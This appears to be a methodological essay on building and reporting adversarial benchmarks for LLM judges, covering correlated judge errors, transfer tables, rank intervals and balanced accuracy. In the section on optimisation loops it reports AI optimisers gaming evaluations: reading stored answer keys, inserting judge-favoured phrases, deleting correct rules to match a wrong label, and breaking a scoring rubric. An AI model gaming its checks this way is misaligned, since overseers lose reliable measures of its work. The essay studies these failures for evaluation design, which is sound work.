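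Scoring each judge only on the other's pairs puts Claude ahead, by 64.3% to 53.9%. This isn't a fair comparison either, because Claude's pairs seem harder in general, and other models also scored lower on them. The larger share of knowledge questions in Claude's set explains little of the difference in difficulty, since giving GPT-4o's set the same mix of subjects would lower both judges' scores on it by only about a point.

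Tan and colleagues expected the bias to affect only the model that had written the answers, so that all other judges could be compared fairly. That would be true if no other judge shared that model's weaknesses.

### How much judges have in common

Judges share many errors. Researchers measure this with the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 MNLI items with 100 human labels each. The average correlation was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent.

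Belonging to the same family made little difference to how strongly two judges correlated. Two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, as did two from Meta, but the three highest values, from 0.56 to 0.60, were all between judges from different companies. Other results are mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them for judges of product data. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a clear family effect for small open models on one dataset and the opposite on another. The fact that a judge and the target come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that the judge is independent.

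The judges' level of ability may matter more. Hossain and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was wrong on only 7% to 9% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation between the errors of leading commercial models and those of small open ones was only 0.07.

These figures allow a rough prediction of transfer. If two judges both have a miss rate of m and their errors have correlation r, the share of one judge's misses that the other also misses is

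m + r(1 − m).

With m = 0.08 and r = 0.56, this gives 0.60, so a set selected against one of these three judges would also be very hard for the other two. The small open judges were wrong on 34% of all pairs, and the version of the formula for unequal miss rates predicts about 45% on the selected ones. On such a set, a small open judge would beat two leading ones, although it makes about four times as many errors on unselected pairs.

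The 60% prediction is uncertain, partly because each leading judge made only about 30 errors on the 400 pairs. The 95% interval for the correlation is 0.42 to 0.68, which gives predictions from 47% to 71%. Some shared "errors" may also be correct verdicts on mislabelled pairs, which would raise the correlation most among accurate judges because they have few other errors. Still, the prediction fits Phang and colleagues' finding that their weakest models gained from the strongest filters.

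### Eval-Pair Matrix: does a judge miss its own model's errors?

A judge can also be connected to the items because the same model wrote the answers. To separate the effect of this connection from that of selection, a test needs several judges, several writers, and items chosen without using the judges' verdicts. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) used such a crossed design in *Eval-Pair Matrix*.

Each question came with source passages, in which a model changed one fact wherever it appeared. In one case, a 48% rise in basketball attendance became a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered each question from the altered passages, so any planted error that reached an answer was in the answering model's own words. The same three models judged every answer against the original passages. The main analysis covers 275 questions. The table shows what percentage of the answers containing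 the planted error each judge failed to flag, calculated from the published detection rates.

| Judge | Answers by GPT-5.4 | Answers by Grok 4.3 | Answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 18 | 17 |
| Grok 4.3 | 22 | 20 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 15 | 9 |

Comparing figures along a row is misleading because the models' answers differ in difficulty. Gemini missed the fewest errors in its own answers, but those answers were also the easiest for the other two judges. Selvam and Ghosh therefore compared judges on the same answer. They took the detection rate of the judge whose model wrote the answer and subtracted the average rate of the other two judges. Across all answers, the difference was −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7), so judges were about as good at catching these errors in their own model's answers as in other models' answers.

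Gemini was the best of the three judges at catching planted errors, so its lead on its own answers doesn't show a particular advantage on its own work. It led the other judges by 6.0 points on its own answers, about 8 on GPT-5.4's, and about 4 on Grok's.

The one remaining gap was that the judge from the same model flagged answers that had avoided the planted error 4.3 points less often than the others did (95% interval 2.0 to 6.6). Selvam and Ghosh attribute this gap to their labels, which record only the planted error, while the judges were asked to report any error. A person reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found that 22 were real errors other than the planted one, two came from wrong labels and one was unclear.

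That explains why the flags looked like false alarms, but not why the judge from the same model raised fewer of them on the same answers. If most of the flags were correct, that judge may have missed real errors. The apparent false alarms were mainly on answers that refused to draw a conclusion or noted conflicting evidence, so the judge may be lenient only on answers like these. One reviewer and 25 cases are too few to establish whether it is lenient at all.

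### When the link helps the judge

A judge can also do better on errors it wrote itself, since a model that plants a kind of error it knows well may also recognise that kind when it judges. Writing the errors seemed to help GPT-5.5 in RankJudge, but not GPT-4 in LLMBar.

Other comparisons found little overall preference among judges for their own or related models. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's scores for five models' tool use with scores calculated by a program. GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by 0.012 on average, within the range for the other four models. But on whether the steps were in the right order, it overrated itself by 0.172 and none of the others by more than 0.008. *Counsel* (2026) found no significant preference among judges of AI agents for models from their own family.

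If one model is both the target judge and the writer of the edits, selection raises its miss rate, while familiarity with its own edits may lower it. These effects can partly cancel, and a single score can't show how large either one is. The builder should therefore use different models for the two roles or vary the model in each role separately.

### Using several target judges

The simplest remedy is to search against several judges. The builder can keep only the errors that all of them miss, or collect the same number of items from the search against each judge.

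Keeping only the errors that every target judge misses removes many that exploit a weakness peculiar to one judge, but it leaves few items and raises the share that are mislabelled. In the example with judges A and B, a pool of 1,000 real errors gives 100 items if only A has to miss them, but 25 if both do. If the pool also contains 20 harmless edits that both judges rightly accept, the mislabelled share before the audit rises from 17% with A alone to 44% with both. Phang and colleagues likewise expected that combining adversary models would reduce the unfairness but require far more resources, and that it would still select examples on which people disagree.

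Adding targets also has diminishing returns because they share errors. Kohli estimates the number of independent judges that a panel is worth as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. For the nine judges, this gives about 2.2, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. Judges of different ability are more useful. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open judges to six leading ones, the estimate rose from 1.9 to 3.8. This describes how much independent information the verdicts contain, so it is only a rough guide to how many different weaknesses a search would find.

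Even when the search targets several judges, the selected items are still unfair to them as a group, because a judge not used in the search has an advantage over all of them.

### Held-out judges and the transfer table

Phang and colleagues recommend against measuring a test's difficulty with the model used to filter it, because held-out judges avoid the direct penalty. However, the developer then can't rank the target judge on those items, and it is often the one they most want to evaluate. A held-out judge can also be so similar to the target that it incurs much of the same penalty.

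A transfer table shows this by listing each judge's miss rate on the items found against each target. In this invented example, judge D was never a target.

| Judge | Control set | Found against A | Found against B | Found against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 15 | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| D | 10 | 25 | 25 | 20 |

C misses more errors than B in the control set, but it seems better on the items found against A, where both are held-out judges and C misses 30% while B misses 40%. B does badly on these items because it shares many of A's weaknesses, which also shows in A's 40% miss rate on the items found against B.

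To compare A and B fairly, the builder can use the items found against C, on which A and B each miss 20%. Two judges should be compared only on items found against other judges, preferably several, since any single one may resemble one of the two more than the other. For JudgeBench, this would mean comparing GPT-4o and Claude on pairs written by a third model. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) tests its method on both existing sets, which is an easier precaution.

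Filling in the full table takes many judge calls and a lot of human auditing. With five judges, 200 items found by searching against each one, and a control set of 200, there are 1,200 items. Running every judge four times on each item takes 24,000 calls, in addition to the five searches. People also have to audit all 1,200 items, compared with 400 for one selected set and its control set.

### Confidence intervals on ranks

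Even on a fair set of items, small differences can put judges in the wrong order. A confidence interval on a judge's rank shows which positions the data allow. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) constructs such intervals by testing every pair of models on the same items, with a correction for the number of tests. For k judges,

best possible rank = 1 + number of judges that are significantly better,
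worst possible rank = k − number of judges that are significantly worse.

The next table applies this to five invented judges and 200 items. The calculations assume independent errors and use a simple correction for the ten pairwise comparisons.

| Judge | Miss rate (%) | Rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 20 | 1 | 1–3 |
| W | 24 | 2 | 1–4 |
| X | 27 | 3 | 1–4 |
| Y | 35 | 4 | 2–4 |
| Z | 50 | 5 | 5 |

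Only Z has a definite position. The set would need about 1,700 items for the gap between V and W to be significant under the same rule. Comparing the judges item by item usually requires fewer items if they share errors. The package *csranks* (2024) calculates intervals either for one chosen competitor or for all of them at once. Calculating them all at once suits a published leaderboard, where readers may look at any row.

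Real rankings can be just as uncertain. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) compared models on programming problems and could separate only three of 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking with 95% confidence. The top model finished first in 57% of the simulated repetitions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) adds that sorting by score favours lucky models, even on a fixed set of held-out tasks, so the winner's score tends to be somewhat too high.

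The calculation has to group related verdicts, such as those from four runs on one item or from several edits of the same answer. Selvam and Ghosh did this by resampling whole questions, together with all their answers and verdicts. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges to compare good and bad answers. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference was significant only if they wrongly counted all ten verdicts on an item as independent.

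Rank intervals require no extra judge calls, but they account only for random variation. In the example with A and B, an interval based on the items found by searching against A would rank B first with high confidence.

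## Reporting the results and deciding what they show

Suppose a builder reports that a judge missed 33 of 100 selected errors on a fresh run. This result supports the conclusion that the judge has a weakness. The builder would need further data to show that the judge overlooks a third of the errors in ordinary summaries, or that anyone can easily get a false summary past it.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

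| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The weakness exists | Audited errors that the judge misses again on fresh runs, although it has the source |
| The weakness is common in ordinary use | A random sample of ordinary answers, which people check for errors without using the judge |
| A search can find the weakness at a given cost | A record of every edit and judge call, including the failed attempts |

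A few items can be enough to show that a weakness exists. If people agree that "Of the 40 patients enrolled, 28 recovered" is wrong, and the judge accepts it in nine of ten fresh runs with the trial report available, the judge has a weakness, however many edits the builder tried first. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming, or deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave, often serves as such an "existence proof". It produces examples of bad behaviour without measuring how often it occurs.

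How often a judge misses errors depends on which errors occur in practice. Suppose a judge misses 55% of errors that name the wrong group of patients and 5% of all other errors. If 1% of the errors in ordinary summaries name the wrong group, the judge misses 5.5% of errors overall. If 40% do, it misses 25%. A search could find the same hard items in both cases.

The control set doesn't settle this either, because it is a random sample of the builder's edits, and planted errors can differ from natural ones, as they did in the programming answers that McAleese and colleagues studied. Measuring frequency directly takes a lot of work, since people have to check about 4,000 ordinary summaries to find 200 errors if 5% of the summaries contain one.

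A claim about how much searching it takes to fool a judge applies to a particular editing model, set of rules and budget. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the judge is sound, and judges can be compared only if the searches use the same budget and the same definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of success were often ambiguous, and that researchers usually can't correct the figures later without very detailed logs. Benchmark builders should therefore publish every candidate perturbation with the judge's verdict, including those that the judge caught.

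### Bowman and Dahl's case against adversarial selection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to tests that keep only examples a current model gets wrong. They were writing about language understanding, but their argument also applies to judges. It rests on these premises:

- A benchmark is valid only if a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a system is better at the task. It therefore has to cover the full range of skills that the task requires.
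- Selecting a model's failures can remove skills that the model has already mastered, even if the task requires them.
- A new model can beat the old one by making fewer errors or merely different ones, because the test leaves out the examples that would expose the different errors.

They conclude that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Suppose judge A catches every swapped unit but misses errors about the patient group. A benchmark made only of errors that A misses would contain no swapped units. Judge B could miss every swapped unit and still get a perfect score on that benchmark, and a developer who replaced A with B would let those errors through.

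Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, adds that any imperfect model will score zero on a test made up only of its errors. Careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority for good reasons, and they too would score zero on a test made up of those disagreements. Bowman calls absolute scores on such tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", but leaves open whether the tests can still be used to compare models.

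Bowman and Dahl prefer larger or harder sets with reliable labels, built without choosing examples because a model fails on them. Such sets become expensive as systems improve. Going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but they estimate that detecting the smaller gain takes about 100 times as much data. The usual formula for comparing two independent scores gives about 12 times as much. They optimistically estimate that a set of 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars.

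Bowman and Dahl's argument rules out using selected items to rank judges or to state how good a judge is. A repeatable miss is still a real error, though, and researchers can still measure how much searching it takes to find one. Bowman and Dahl suggest occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid errors for each system, alongside regular tests on unselected data.

### The argument for looking at rare errors

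In a talk summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Christopher Potts of Stanford University recommended adversarial tests because systems with "human-level" scores still failed on inputs that people find easy, such as the misspelling "Father Chrostmas".

Another reason is that developers use judges to choose between outputs and to train models, so they tend to keep outputs that a judge overrates. Suppose 1% of candidate answers contain a flaw that always earns the top score, while 10% of the other answers earn it. If the developer keeps only answers with the top score, the flawed share rises to 9%. If each new round of answers has the same flawed share as the answers just kept, that share reaches 50% after the second round and 91% after the third. Developers would get little warning of this from a miss rate averaged over ordinary answers.

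The argument assumes that the model can produce the flaw, that later answers inherit it, and that no other check removes it. Whether real optimisation works like this is an empirical question.

### What optimisation loops found in practice

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such loops, mainly for reviewing contracts. One model rewrote the instructions of an AI agent or a judge, and the loop kept the changes that improved the score. Wahi concludes that the search sought out errors in the evaluation. The four main cases had different causes:

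| What happened | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|
| The optimiser added phrases that a judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more precisely. | Judge |
| Agents read stored answer keys and scored 100%. Without access to the keys, the score was 68.1%. | Test environment |
| A software bug had labelled a faulty contract as compliant. The optimiser deleted correct tax rules to match the label. | Gold label |
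| The optimiser replaced a judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. The software turned the unreadable output into scores of 3, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. | Scoring software |

Of these cases, only the favoured phrases show a weakness in a judge. A benchmark of planted errors would not have revealed the stored answer keys or the software fault, and a perfect judge would not have prevented them. The cases are good evidence that optimisation can exploit any part of a scoring system, but weaker evidence that a judge's rare misses matter, especially since the judge weighted its favoured phrases heavily.

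They also don't show how often this happens. Wahi collected the failures while pursuing other goals, used models from a single family, and ran each measurement once on sets of 9 to 100 cases. In the largest run, none of the system's safeguards were needed.

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the idea in a controlled experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks, eight per round for 12 rounds, and the two best solutions became the starting point for the next round. Half of the score came from unit tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, in a standard configuration of the DeepEval evaluation package. Gozel measured true correctness with additional tests that the search couldn't access.

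One task was to merge number intervals that overlap or touch. The faulty solutions also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which do not touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 solutions scored at least 0.8 despite failing the hidden tests. The judge cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. On a duration-parsing task, 37 and 41 solutions scored well despite being wrong, but both runs ended with correct code. The other two tasks showed no gap between the judge's scores and the hidden test results because the model wrote correct solutions from the start.

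With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, only 4 of 96 interval solutions were wrong but highly rated, and the run ended with correct code. Haiku also solved the interval task in all three of its attempts, while Opus solved it in one of three. The weakness therefore depended on the combination of judge and task, and choosing Opus, the generally stronger model, would have given worse results here.

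The gap on the interval task appeared in the first round, before selection could have had any effect. The experiment therefore shows that selection can preserve a common error that the judge rewards, but not that it can make a rare error common. The comparison with Haiku is based on a single run.

### Would a training process find the same errors?

A benchmark's search makes only small, plausible edits to sound answers, whereas a model in training writes whole answers without those limits unless the developer adds them. A plausibility limit would exclude the gibberish that Bukharin and colleagues' attacker produced. The phrases in Wahi's loop also differ from a benchmark's edits because they were not planted errors.

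The judge may also have different information in use than it had in the benchmark. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) examined judges that guide a system as it converts tables into markup. Without a correct version for comparison, the judge relied on markup conventions it had learned, which differed from those of the target data. The paper concludes that good performance on an evaluation benchmark doesn't guarantee that a judge's scores will be useful for guiding such a system.

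There is some evidence of overlap, since the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues repaired using their attacks stayed reliable for longer in training. But their attacker could write whole answers freely, as a model in training can, so the result provides little evidence about three-word edits in a trial summary.

The possibility of optimisation is therefore a good reason to search for rare errors, but the miss rate on selected items doesn't predict what training will exploit. A builder who makes that prediction should test it by running a short optimisation against the judge and checking the results with something the optimisation cannot influence. Gozel's whole experiment cost about £27 in model calls. A test on trial summaries would cost more because people would have to check the final texts.

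### Why false alarms must count

A judge that rejects every answer gets a perfect score on a test that contains only errors. Suppose a strict judge catches 70% of planted errors and flags 30% of sound answers, while a lenient judge catches 60% and flags 5%. The strict judge scores higher if only misses count. The lenient judge scores higher on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of errors caught and the share of sound answers left unflagged. The strict judge gets (70 + 70) ÷ 2 = 70%, and the lenient one gets (60 + 95) ÷ 2 = 77.5%.

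*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this measure because it doesn't depend on the proportion of faulty answers in the test. It ranks judges in the same order as discrimination, which is 0.40 for the strict judge and 0.55 for the lenient one. Discrimination is also the fraction of a real difference between two models that remains in the judge's verdicts. If one model writes faulty summaries 20% of the time and another 10%, the strict judge flags 38% and 34% of their summaries, a gap of four points. The lenient judge flags 16% and 10.5%, a gap of 5.5 points.

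Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy can rank judges in opposite orders. In a test by Collot and colleagues in which 8.3% of answers broke a safety rule, one judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other answers. Another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most answers were harmless, but the first had higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. In their other example, which has 200 violations, the judges' balanced accuracies differ by only about one point, which is less than one standard error if the judges err independently.

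Balanced accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which may not suit how the judge will be used. If 10 of 1,000 answers are faulty, the strict judge catches seven and the lenient judge six, but the strict judge also raises 297 false alarms, compared with about 50. Whether catching one more error is worth nearly 250 extra false alarms depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do, so a report should give the rates of both as well as balanced accuracy.

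The miss rate for these calculations has to come from unselected errors. The same is true when a developer uses a judge's error rates to correct a model's score, a method described in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

share of sound answers = (share accepted − miss rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge accepts 77.5% of a model's summaries, misses 10% of errors and has a false alarm rate of 15%. The formula estimates the share of error-free summaries as (0.775 − 0.10) ÷ 0.75 = 90%. Using the 33% miss rate from selected items would lower the estimate to 86%, making the model look worse than it is.

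Even correct average error rates can mislead if the judge assesses some models better than others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower on one judge's raw verdicts. When both scores were corrected with the same error rates, Gemma was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's discrimination was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates and discrimination with confidence intervals, checking them separately for each model, and making a weaker claim if the error rates or discrimination are poor.

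### A report for the trial summaries

The next table is a complete report for the invented benchmark of trial summaries, using the earlier pool of 1,020 edits. Judge A is the target and judge B is held out. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Target judge | Judge A, version of 1 September 2026; full prompt, rubric and settings published; has the whole trial report |
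| Original answers | 120 summaries that reviewers found sound; A accepted 102, which supplied the edits |
| Search | Ten edits per summary from one editing model, without feedback; each error must change the recovery rate by at least ten points |
| Budget | 1,020 edits and 1,140 judge calls, including 120 for the originals |
| Candidates kept | 120, each after one miss |
| Audit of selected items | 20 harmless edits removed, 100 real errors left |
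| Audit of control set | 204 edits drawn at random, 4 harmless ones removed, 200 real errors left |
| A's misses on the control set | 20 of 200, or 10% (7–15%) |
| A's misses on selected items, fresh run | 33 of 100, or 33% (25–43%) |
| A's false alarms on the originals | 18 of 120, or 15% (10–22%) |
| B's misses on the control set | 20 of 200, or 10% (7–15%) |
| B's misses on selected items | 18 of 100, or 18% (12–27%) |
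| B's false alarms on the originals | 6 of 120, or 5% (2–10%) |
| Balanced accuracy, from control set and originals | A 87.5%, B 92.5% |
| Summaries with at least one real miss by A | 10% after one edit, 38% after five, 57% after ten |
| Frequency in ordinary summaries | Not measured |

Judge A has a repeatable weakness, because it again missed a third of the selected errors but missed only a tenth of the control set. The search needed 1,020 edits to find 33 misses that recurred, about 31 edits for each. The 57% success rate applies to someone who can try ten edits on a summary and needs the judge to accept only one.

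B seems the better judge, but only because it raises fewer false alarms. Its lower miss rate on the selected items isn't evidence that it is better, since the builder selected those items against A. The builder would also need a transfer table to rank several judges on selected items.

The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat edits of the same summary as independent. They also leave out variation between editing models and auditors. A short version for an abstract could read: "Judge A missed 10% of randomly drawn planted errors and 33% of errors selected for difficulty, with a false alarm rate of 15%."

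Bowman proposes that writers describing such failures state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current models, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. The table names the judge and discloses the selection, but the writer would still have to compare A with current models in the surrounding text.

### When to rebuild the set

Papers can keep citing failures found in one model long after better models appear. Bowman gives the example of a 2017 study that added misleading text to reading-comprehension questions. The best system it tested scored 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019, a newer model scored 69, but later papers still cited the study as evidence about current systems.

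If the judge's model, prompt, rubric or software changes, the builder needs to run the judge again on both sets. The human labels can stay, because they describe the answers and not the judge. Results on the control set remain comparable between versions. The old selected items, however, were chosen against the earlier version, so the new one has some of the advantage that a held-out judge has. A lower miss rate on those items may only mean that the judge now makes its errors on other items.

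Gozel's experiment shows how that can happen. In a second set of runs, the judge solved each task itself and then compared the candidates with its solution. On the interval task, the number of wrong but highly rated solutions fell from 90 and 93 to zero in both runs. On the duration task, where the judge's own solution was wrong, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. After a change like this to the judge, the builder has to search again with the same rules and budget and publish a new selected set.

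Even a small software update can change a prompt. In a survey of evaluation packages, Gozel recorded the version and a digital fingerprint of every judge configuration, then checked them again on the day of submission. By then, one package had changed three prompts, but none of the changes affected the findings.

The builder also has to replace items once a judge has trained on them or developers have tuned its prompt on them. This includes control items, because memorised items lower the miss rate on both sets. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories, and the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores on 80% of them. With the same prompt, they matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54, which implies matches on 12 of the 15 tuning directories and 16 (41%) of the other 39. Part of this gap may come from the labels, since experts scored the 15 directories and a model scored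 the rest.

The builder can detect such effects by keeping part of each set private and comparing a judge's results on the public and private items. A much lower miss rate on the public items suggests the judge has seen them. Wahi also recommends "canary" cases that no honest system can pass. In the trial benchmark, the builder could include ten plainly sound summaries, label them as faulty in the published key, and leave them out of the score. A judge that rejects all ten but few other sound summaries has probably learned the key.
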